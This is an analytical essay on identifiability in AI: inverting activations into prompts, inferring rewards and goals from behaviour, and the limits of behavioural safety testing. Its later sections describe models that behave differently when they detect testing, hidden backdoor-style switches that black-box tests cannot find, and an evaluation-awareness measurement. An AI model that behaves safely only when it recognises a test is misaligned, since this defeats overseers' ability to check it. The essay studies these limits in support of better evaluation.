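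This ambiguity arises partly because the observer sees only the most probable tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proves that if an observer knows the weights and the exact probabilities of all outputs, then with probability one only one hidden prompt fits. Enough randomly sampled answers would reveal those probabilities, so an observer with the weights can structurally identify the hidden prompt from random samples, even when the single most probable answer is not enough to identify it. With a realistic number of samples, the prompt may still be practically unidentifiable.

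Some language models have a state that isn't text. Mamba models carry a fixed-length list of numbers from one token to the next and update it with a step-by-step version of the linear equations above. The argument about the window of text does not cover this kind of state. The standard rank test does not apply directly either, because it assumes fixed matrices and Mamba's matrices change with the input (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*).

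### Recovering the prompt from the activations

The inference can also run in the other direction, from activations to text. A transformer computes its next-token probabilities from the final activations at the last token of a prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same activations there.

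For any two different prompts, the distance between their activations is a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough (analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore also give them different activations with probability one. This holds for all pairs at once, because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length. Training preserves the property, because a step of gradient descent (the standard training method) almost never maps a region with volume into a set without any.

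The theorem assumes random starting weights from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. It also excludes ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The conclusion fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same internal code, since swapping one for the other would then change nothing.

Computers round numbers, so the property also needs testing. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several language models and found no two with the same activations. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting as identical was 0.000001. They then took ten prompts with especially similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs per model. They also found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits. In *Transformer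 Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations themselves and found no matches at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded activations. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs the activations at every position in the text. Those at the last position are enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between whether there is a single correct text and whether it can be computed efficiently.

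The theorem also makes Liu and colleagues' definition of meaning very narrow. If no two prompts share the same activations, each text is the only member of its set, so a sentence and its paraphrase have different "meanings".

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information does not explain why a probe (a small model trained to read a property off the activations) fails. They are right about information in the prompt. But the theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. That network's activations determine the whole prompt, including whether it contains a false sentence, but this is no reason to think that the network has a belief about the sentence. The presence of information in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

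### Putting names to the numbers

A researcher with the weights and the prompt can compute every activation, so neither the weights nor the internal state has to be inferred. But the map from activations to concepts such as "belief" or "goal" remains unidentified.

Suppose one number inside a model is high whenever the prompt says the user is a doctor, and the model then gives drug doses it otherwise withholds. The number might represent "the user is a doctor", "this user may have medical details" or "this is a professional setting". All three may fit ordinary prompts equally well. A prompt from a doctor who isn't allowed such details could separate the first two, but a researcher would have to think of both before trying it. In the drug model, by contrast, the equations specify all the alternatives in advance.

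The choice of coordinates is a problem here too. If two units in a layer have activations of 5 and 3, their sum is 8 and their difference is 2, and either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other. Reading the activations does not show whether a concept corresponds to one of the units, to the sum, to the difference or to none of these.

Interventions can rule out some interpretations, and AI researchers can intervene almost freely. One popular method changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under similar assumptions that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the resulting activations. Even if someone designs the vector to match another prompt's activations at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. Steering experiments therefore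 show how a model behaves in internal states that text alone would not produce.

Mishra and colleagues go further and conclude that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but this does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns exact matches between activations, and almost any change to the activations would destroy such a match, even a change too small to affect the output. Different activations can also lead to the same text. Their experiments on three models are more relevant, because the prompts they found when searching for a match produced activations far from the steered ones. But these searches could cover only a small fraction of possible prompts.

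### Where the comparison with biology holds

| | Biologist with a compartmental model | Researcher with a network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | A hypothesis that may be wrong | Exact |
| Parameters | Named, with unknown values | Unnamed, with known values |
| Internal state | Partly measurable, with noise | Readable in full |
| Interventions | Slow, costly and limited by safety | Almost unlimited, on identical copies |
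| What may remain unidentified | The values of named quantities | Which concepts the numbers represent, if any |

The comparison holds best for people who can see only a model's outputs. They face the same symmetries as the biologist, and the same remedies can help them.

The comparison with biology holds less well for a researcher who has the weights. Biologists try to find the value of a quantity they have already named, whereas AI researchers already have the values and are trying to name what they represent. They know the network's exact equations, but no term in them is labelled "goal" or "belief", and researchers have not agreed on further equations that would connect these words to the activations. The biological tests therefore have no named parameter to check.

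## Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goal, represented as a reward function, from its behaviour. A reward function gives each state and action a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses this function, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question of how to infer goals from behaviour to control theory, where Kalman asked a version of it in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000) were among the first to treat it in machine learning. They considered an agent that always takes the best action. Many reward functions fit such an agent, including any reward that is the same everywhere, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell's method picks the reward under which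 the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this choice is a convention that cannot be tested against the data.

Someone who only wants to imitate the agent can use any reward that fits its observed behaviour. But Cao and colleagues argue that predicting what the agent will do after its surroundings change may require knowing the specific reward it is pursuing.

### What perfect observation would determine

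Suppose an agent moves between states by taking actions. An observer knows how often the agent takes each action in each state (its policy) and where each action leads. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by the discount γ for each step it has to wait, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Many theorems therefore concern a soft-optimal agent, which takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Let V(s) be the value of state s, roughly the total discounted reward the agent expects from there on. The value of taking action a in state s is then

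Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is an average over the states the action may lead to. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where λ sets how random its choices are.

Economists use the same model under another name. In their version, the agent always picks the best action, and its choices look random because the payoffs include random amounts the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions are observationally equivalent, so records of an agent's choices cannot show whether it really randomises.

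If λ = 1, the probability π(a|s) of each action satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The observer knows the left side, but the reward and the values on the right are both unknown. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same policy exactly when there is some function Φ of the state for which

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

Changing a reward this way is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Kang credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economic models in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved it for soft-optimal agents.

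The proof has two parts. If two rewards give the same policy, their equations for log π have the same left side. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the formula above, with Φ equal to the difference between the two value functions. Conversely, for any Φ, adding Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)] to the reward raises the value of every state s by Φ(s), because the raised values solve the new equations and those equations have only one solution. The value of every action in s also rises by Φ(s), so the policy stays the same.

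Along any path, the added amounts cancel except for Φ at the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The ambiguity therefore has 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state.

### Two rewards that fit equally well

Suppose an agent starts in state S, where action A leads to state X and action B leads to state Y. The episode ends after one step in X or Y. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and the agent picks A 73 per cent of the time. A soft-optimal agent does this when A is worth 1 more than B, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

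Reward 1 gives 1 for taking action A, Reward 2 gives 1.11 for being in X, and both give 0 otherwise. The reward in X comes one step later, so its discounted value at S is 0.9 × 1.11, which is also about 1. Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. The potential that turns Reward 1 into Reward 2 is 1.11 at X and zero everywhere else.

There are infinitely many others. If we set every value V to zero, the reward is log π, which is −0.31 for A and −1.31 for B. An agent with this reward never needs to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

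Suppose someone changes action A so that it leads to Y, and the agent knows this. An agent with Reward 1 still picks A 73 per cent of the time, because it is rewarded for the action itself. An agent with Reward 2 picks A 50 per cent of the time, because neither action leads to X any more.

This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Their theorem applies when the shaping term depends on where the agent actually lands. If we shaped Reward 1 that way, it would give 1 for taking A and landing in Y, while Reward 2 gives 0. The two rewards matched earlier only because A never led to Y, so the observer had no evidence about this case.

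*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this failure. In its setting, the reward can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. The policy then reveals only the average reward over the next states that can occur, and nothing about transitions that never happen. If a change in the environment alters where an action leads, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new environment.

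The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute the best policy in the environment the data came from.

### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the choice

One remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known. Economists call this an anchor action. In a classic model of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies its cost. If the anchor's reward is zero, the equation for log π becomes

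V(s) = γ·E[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s)

The values are now the only unknowns, and this equation has one solution, which determines the remaining rewards. In the example, we might assume that the rewards for B and for being in X or Y are zero. Then V(S) is 1.31, the reward for A is 1, and Reward 1 is the only solution.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which preferences between actions the model can represent. The anchor is harmless for describing behaviour in the original environment. But if Reward 2 is the true one, the normalised model predicts that the agent will pick A 73 per cent of the time after the rerouting, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

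Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, never on the action. This rules out Reward 1. It also establishes that X's reward is 1.11 higher than Y's, but does not determine the individual rewards of X, Y and S. Cao and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible result, the rewards can be identified up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the example, X and Y are linked because the agent can reach either from S, but no action leads to S, so S is not linked to them.

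Data can show that the state-only assumption is false. If two actions lead to the same state, an agent whose reward depends only on states must take them equally often. An agent that still picks A 73 per cent of the time when both actions lead to Y therefore has no state-only reward. By contrast, an anchor that sets one action's reward to zero in every state can fit any soft-optimal behaviour.

Some methods try to use the data to separate reward from potential in an agent's preferences. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one program imitates the expert while another tries to tell the imitation from the original. Kang shows that even perfect training of this kind recovers only log π, which the observer already had. Getting a reward from log π requires perfect training, a reward that depends only on the state, actions with deterministic results, and suitable links between states.

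Experiments can settle what would otherwise have to be assumed. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are enough to identify a reward up to a constant if they come from agents with the same reward but different discounts or different environments, and if these differ enough. In the example, the percentage of the time that each agent picks A would be:

| | Original | A rerouted to Y | Discount of 0.5 |
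|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Reward 2 | 73 | 50 | 64 |

Rerouting A reveals how much more the agent values taking A than taking B, regardless of what follows. Subtracting this difference from the original preference gives how much more it values reaching X than reaching Y. Neither step needs an anchor or a state-only reward.

The experiment still assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. The change must also be large enough to show up in real data. Suppose A leads to Y only 1 per cent of the time and to X otherwise. An agent with Reward 2 would then pick A 72.9 per cent of the time instead of 73.1. An observer would need about 200,000 choices for this difference to be twice the standard error, so the reward is hard to identify in practice even though it is structurally identifiable from this experiment.

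Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Their measure of error excludes differences between rewards that leave behaviour unchanged. The guarantee therefore does not help to choose between Reward 1 and Reward 2, however many demonstrations there are.

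Asking someone to compare outcomes can reveal more than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, the error rates determine the reward for every possible transition. A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because perfect answers give only the order of the options. However, the result assumes that errors follow one exact formula, and people's errors may not.

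### When the decision rule is also unknown

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. People depart from rational choice in systematic ways, and an observer who treats every repeated mistake as a preference will infer the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's goal and their decision rule.

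We can describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

Suppose an agent always takes the action that leads to X. It may want to be in X and plan well. It may want to avoid X but always choose the worst action by its own standards. Or it may want nothing and act from a fixed habit. In general, a planner p with reward R behaves exactly like a second planner that is given reward −R and reverses its sign before applying p.

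The rerouting experiment cannot distinguish the rational agent that wants X from the anti-rational agent that wants to avoid it, because both respond to every change of environment in the same way. A habit that specifies what to do in every situation can also match them.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function consistent with the behaviour of the person being helped makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

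When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this does not favour the right one. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair can be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Adding a few lines to that shortest program is enough to describe the policy as a fixed habit with no reward, or as the behaviour of an agent rewarded only for doing what it does anyway. These unhelpful explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

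Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Behaviour alone does not supply this information, because it depends on what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about that, and even one person's view may change with the order of the questions. They call this part of the argument a conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

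### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol. They reply that no reasonable language would be like this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The language also affects whether simplicity favours R or −R. A common way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program. If reversing both signs took 10 extra bits, the rational explanation would be about a thousand times more probable. But a different language could reverse this advantage, and observing the agent can't show which language to use. The advantage also wouldn't help the rational explanation against the fixed habit, if the habit is simpler than both.

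Another reply is that seemingly irrational behaviour may be rational for a person with limited time and memory, who might do best by using shortcuts. This would narrow the range of planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann respond that narrowing it this way is extremely difficult in practice. Explaining human biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment would also require assuming that people aim for roughly what evolution selects for, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann reject.

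People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They propose looking for these "normative assumptions", since a few might be enough to infer the rest from data. One approach they mention starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent's systematic errors. This may work well if the starting assumption is nearly right, but the data still cannot show that it is.

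The result is also less troubling for someone who only wants to predict the agent. The rational agent with reward R and the anti-rational one with −R will never act differently, so an observer who picks the wrong one loses no accuracy. An interpretationist might want nothing beyond that accuracy. Explaining the agent's behaviour as a fixed habit is different, because in practice an observer sees only part of the policy. The observer can use a goal, but not a list of past actions, to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, and repeated correct predictions give an explanation some support. For AI systems, observers can also use evidence besides behaviour, since developers know what they trained a model to do and researchers can look inside it for signs of a habit or a plan.

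### A known goal with unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues study this case. Their main theorems assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the results of its decisions in its original environment. They call such an agent grounded. The observer does not know what the agent believes causes those results.

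One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is for patients to recover. In its original environment, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The developers then want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at this level.

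For the 40 per cent who would have had this level anyway, the drug changes nothing. There is no evidence about how the other 60 per cent would respond. Treatment 1 therefore cures at least 40 per cent of all patients and possibly all of them, while treatment 0 cures between 20 and 80 per cent, so the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent, and in the other, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent. An observer cannot tell which model the system believes, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

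The bounds become more useful when the new situation was already common in the original environment. If 90 per cent of patients had this blood pressure to begin with, treatment 1 would cure at least 90 per cent and treatment 0 at most 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that their condition is exact for this kind of change, meaning that whenever it does not rule out a decision, some set of beliefs consistent with the data would lead the agent to make it. Data from several environments can narrow the bounds further.

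Vague information about the change is much less useful. If the system learns only that blood pressure will work differently in some unspecified way, its past behaviour rules out no decision. Questions about the system's motives can also be impossible to answer. Bellot and colleagues say an agent intends to be fair if it believes that a person's outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the range of believed differences that fit the data is always exactly one unit wide and includes zero. Such behaviour alone therefore cannot show that an agent intends to be unfair, or that it comes close to intending to be fair.

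Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. If the agent's beliefs about its original environment may be slightly wrong, then for one choice of the permitted error, treatment 1 could be up to 55 percentage points worse than treatment 0, rather than 40. The agent may also have learned to pursue something that only resembles the intended goal, such as its own measure of recovery. If this measure correctly registers at least 90 per cent of real recoveries, treatment 1 could be up to 64 points worse by that measure. With no assumption about how the learned goal relates to the intended one, the bound is 100 points, and observing the agent's behaviour gives no information about what it will do.

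All of these predictions also need the agent to act in the same way whether or not it detects that someone is testing it.

### Measuring goal-directedness

An easier question is how strongly an agent pursues a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on prediction. For each level of success an agent could achieve at the goal, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level. It then takes the one of these policies that best predicts the agent's behaviour and scores the agent by how accurate those predictions are. An agent that acts at random scores zero.

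In the example with states X and Y, an agent that always picks A scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching X, the most possible for a choice between two actions. The agent that picks A 73 per cent of the time scores about 0.16 bits. It gets the same score if the goal is taking action A, so the measure does not distinguish Reward 1 from Reward 2. An agent that always picks B also scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching X, because the method includes policies with low success, and only one policy never reaches X. A high score therefore shows that the goal matters to the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent seeks it or avoids it.

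*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures an agent's goal-directedness by comparing two ways of generating policies. One might pick a policy at random, for example, while the other picks a reward function at random and finds the best policy for it. The measure is the ratio between the probabilities that these two methods would produce the agent's policy. Researchers don't have to name a goal in advance, but the result depends on how they generate the policies.

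*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures only show how well a formal model fits the system. Some of its objections concern unusual cases, such as a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. The proposed measure gives this mouse a score of zero, which seems right, but the paper objects that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is a problem of identifiability, and putting cheese in the maze would help to solve it.

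A harder objection concerns how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these by offering different foods, but some more specific description will always remain untested. The same problem would arise for a language model that appears to protect its own weights. The paper also considers two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

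The difficulty of calculating a score is a practical problem and does not show that there is nothing to measure. The objection about descriptions is stronger, because no amount of behaviour in a fixed set of environments would settle it. But it shows only that a score depends on the stated goals and environments. Speed also depends on a chosen reference point, such as a train or the ground, and people can measure it objectively once they have chosen one. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the goal, environment and formula will get the same score. They may still disagree about which goals to include, and the agent's behaviour does not settle that.

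A low score may also mean that an agent lacks ability rather than motivation. The paper discusses a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do on simpler tasks, then calculates how well it could perform on the full task using those abilities. The gap between this calculated performance and its actual performance indicates how willing it is to pursue the goal. The method requires the agent to try its best on the simpler tasks, and someone who observes only its behaviour has to assume that it does.

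### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An outsider may know that a model was trained this way but not know the reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward from the models' answers.

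They first trained several models to produce less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They therefore knew the true reward and could check their results against it. They then collected answers from each model before and after this training, and treated the later answer to each prompt as the preferred one. Finally, they looked for a reward that scores the preferred answers higher and is a weighted sum of numbers describing the text.

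Many weightings satisfy this condition. Patel and colleagues add a second component to the reward. They train it only on pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and they require a wider gap between the two scores. They report that the inferred rewards match the true one more closely than those from standard methods and vary less between runs. When they used an inferred reward to retrain a model, toxicity fell nearly as far as with the true reward.

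They also prove that the additional requirements reduce the set of rewards that fit. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if a reward already scores the preferred answer even slightly higher, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number will produce any required gap. The requirement therefore excludes smaller copies of a reward but keeps larger ones that rank every pair of answers the same way. Limiting the size of the weights would make the requirement exclude more, but the researcher chooses that limit rather than observing it in the model. The experiments are better evidence that the method helps.

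Language models avoid one difficulty in the earlier example. Patel and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action, after which nothing else happens. No later state exists to which an observer could wrongly assign the reward, so potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. Suppose that training maximised the reward with a penalty, of known strength, for moving away from the original model, and that it found the exact optimum. Someone who knew both models' probabilities could then calculate the reward for each answer as

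r(prompt, answer) = λ·log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for that prompt

This would show how much more reward one answer earned than another answer to the same prompt, but not whether an answer about medicine earned more than one about cooking, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

The formula also gives a reward for any two models, even if nobody trained the second one by reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result, that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations is equivalent to inferring a reward from the class of rewards that are logarithms of action probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple example, an agent that is rewarded for whatever it does anyway. So finding a reward that fits a language model's answers is not by itself evidence that the model has a goal. A reward inferred from one set of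 prompts would be some evidence if it predicted the model's answers to very different prompts better than a direct imitation of the model did.

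## Behavioural tests of models that can recognise a test

Observing a system can change how it behaves. Some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it, so a hundred readings at the clinic can be consistent and still differ from the patient's blood pressure at home. Safety tests of language models have the same weakness, because a model reads the whole test prompt, which may look different from what ordinary users write.

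Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. Many researchers also use the term when a model recognises a test, whether or not it then acts differently. Showing that a model recognises a test and showing that its behaviour depends on signs of testing require separate evidence.

Suppose one model never helps a user forge a prescription, while another refuses only when the prompt looks like a test. Both pass every test that looks like a test. When two reward functions fit the same behaviour, an observer could change the environment and see whether agents with those rewards act differently, much as biologists vary an input. But a new test can distinguish these two models only if the second model doesn't recognise it as a test, and the testers may not know which features it would recognise.

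### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats safety testing as a problem of identifiability. It starts from an evaluation regime, a finite testing procedure such as a benchmark or a series of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Only a finite subset of all possible conversations can occur under the regime.

A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would respond in every possible conversation. It could be a reward function or a set of rules, and the argument works for either. The model also receives a signal z, which is any information correlated with the regime. The prompt's format or the sampling settings could carry this signal, even if they don't reveal for certain that a test is under way. The model's responses only have to vary with z, so the model doesn't need a concept of a test. The hypothesis gives a probability π_θ(a | h, z) for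 each response a after conversation h when the signal has the value z.

The indistinguishability set is the equivalence class of the true hypothesis when the only observations are the results of this test.

The theorem has three premises:

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
2. The class of hypotheses includes some whose responses depend on the signal.
3. Two hypotheses in the class agree on every tested conversation and differ on some others.

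It concludes that no test within this regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. In the proof, the probability of a test record is a product of the tester's probabilities for each message and the model's probabilities for each response, averaged over the signal values that occur in tests. Each factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of every record is too.

The third premise almost states the conclusion. The proof does not address whether such a pair exists among the models that training could produce, which is the question that matters in practice.

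Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to give one fixed label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. After ordinary training on about 1,500 examples, it chose the right label every time on new prompts with the same announcements. This shows that a real network can learn to behave differently when told it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro takes the result as evidence against the hope that training naturally avoids such conditional behaviour. The evidence is weak, because the experiment rewarded that behaviour directly, which developers don't aim to do when they train a model to be helpful and harmless.

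The switch also depended on particular wording, so the model had learned something narrower than recognising a test. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of cases. Only one of the 1,440 reworded announcements of ordinary use produced the label for ordinary use.

### What awareness adds to finite testing

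The proof does not use the second premise. Even two models that ignore the signal completely satisfy the theorem if they differ in one untested conversation. In this sense the result also holds for a pocket calculator, since a thousand correct sums do not prove that the next one will be correct.

A finite number of tests can still show that a model's failures are probably rare. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random from those the model will have in real use, and the model responds as it would outside a test. If it passes every test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of real conversations, because a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The tester does not learn what the model would do in any particular untested conversation.

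Evaluation awareness removes this remedy. The proof places no restriction on how a model responds to values of the signal that never occur in tests, so two models can respond differently outside tests even to messages the tester has tried. If every test begins with the same telltale instructions, testing every possible user message would not tell the models apart. Santos-Grueiro argues that this distinguishes the problem from an ordinary shortage of data. The test helps to determine the behaviour it measures, and more data from the same regime has the same flaw.

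A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. An agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the test layouts, but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 simulated episodes, the first agent failed in 0.009 per cent of tests and 0.024 per cent of deployment episodes, while the second failed in 0.008 per cent of tests and 48.4 per cent of deployment episodes.

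The paper also describes a third agent, which tries to avoid the lava but needs the guardrails to find its way. Passing the test does not show whether, without the guardrails, an agent would take shortcuts or get lost. Both are "evaluation-aware" under Santos-Grueiro's definition, but only the shortcut-taker has a different aim, and a developer would want to fix them differently.

### How many tests would find a rare condition

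Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies a related problem. A model has a hidden switch and behaves exactly like a safe model while the switch is off. The switch is on for a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in real use. The switch need not involve recognising tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in testing and then goes to a customer in a snowy region.

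If the condition arises in 1 in 1,000 tests, the probability that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. About 3,000 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition at least once, and about 4,600 would give 99 per cent. A test that meets the condition reveals the problem only if the model visibly fails. If the unsafe model misbehaves in only half of these cases, 1,000 tests find nothing about 61 per cent of the time.

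This is a practical failure of identification, and enough tests will overcome it. If the switch is never on during a recognisable test, ε is zero, no number of such tests will detect the switch, and the failure is structural. A model that responds to signs of testing can turn a practical failure into a structural one.

Srivastava also bounds how well a tester can estimate the average harm per conversation in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a safe model causes no harm, while an unsafe one has its switch on in half of real conversations and does the maximum harm each time. Their average harms are 0 and 0.5. If the tests never meet the condition, the tester has the same evidence about both models, and any single estimate will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Allowing for the chance that m tests do meet it, Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models the expected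 error is no smaller than

(δ·L/4)·(1 − ε)^m

where L is the extra harm when the switch is on. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this minimum is 11 percentage points after 100 tests, 4.6 after 1,000 and less than 0.1 after 5,000.

Srivastava's second result covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. The condition is scattered so randomly over the inputs that earlier answers give no clue to where it is, and m attempts find it with a probability of at most m·ε. But a condition scattered this way is just as rare in real use as in tests, so the guaranteed error is small. With ε at 1 in 1,000, it is about 0.02 percentage points after 100 attempts.

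Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to cover a switch whose trigger is rare in tests and common in use. The trigger is a kind of secret password that the deployment environment can generate but the tester cannot. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power can tell the unsafe model from the safe one much better than by guessing. These are worst cases that a designer would have to build, and Srivastava does not conclude that ordinary trained models contain such switches.

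### The case for internal access

Srivastava argues that looking inside the model avoids these limits. The tester uses a probe that reports, with some errors, whether the switch is on. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of "on" cases it identifies correctly plus the same share for "off" cases, minus 1, so a probe that guesses has a quality of zero. Srivastava proves that a number of samples proportional to 1/γ² is enough. With a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases, estimating the average harm to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from tests.

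The result assumes that the hidden state is either on or off, that the probe is better than chance, and that the tester knows the probe's error rates well enough to correct for them. It also assumes that the tester has samples from real use, which the testers in the other theorems do not have. This last assumption matters more than the probe, because a tester who can score the harm in each conversation can reach the same precision with about 740 random conversations from real use and no internal access.

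A probe would still be useful where harm in real use is hard to score, because it could show how often the switch is on. But the tester would then have to learn from tests how harmful the "on" state is, which is impossible if the switch never comes on in a test. The theorem shows how to use a working probe but leaves open how to get one, so it does not show that internal access solves the problem of evaluation awareness.

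### Measurements from late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

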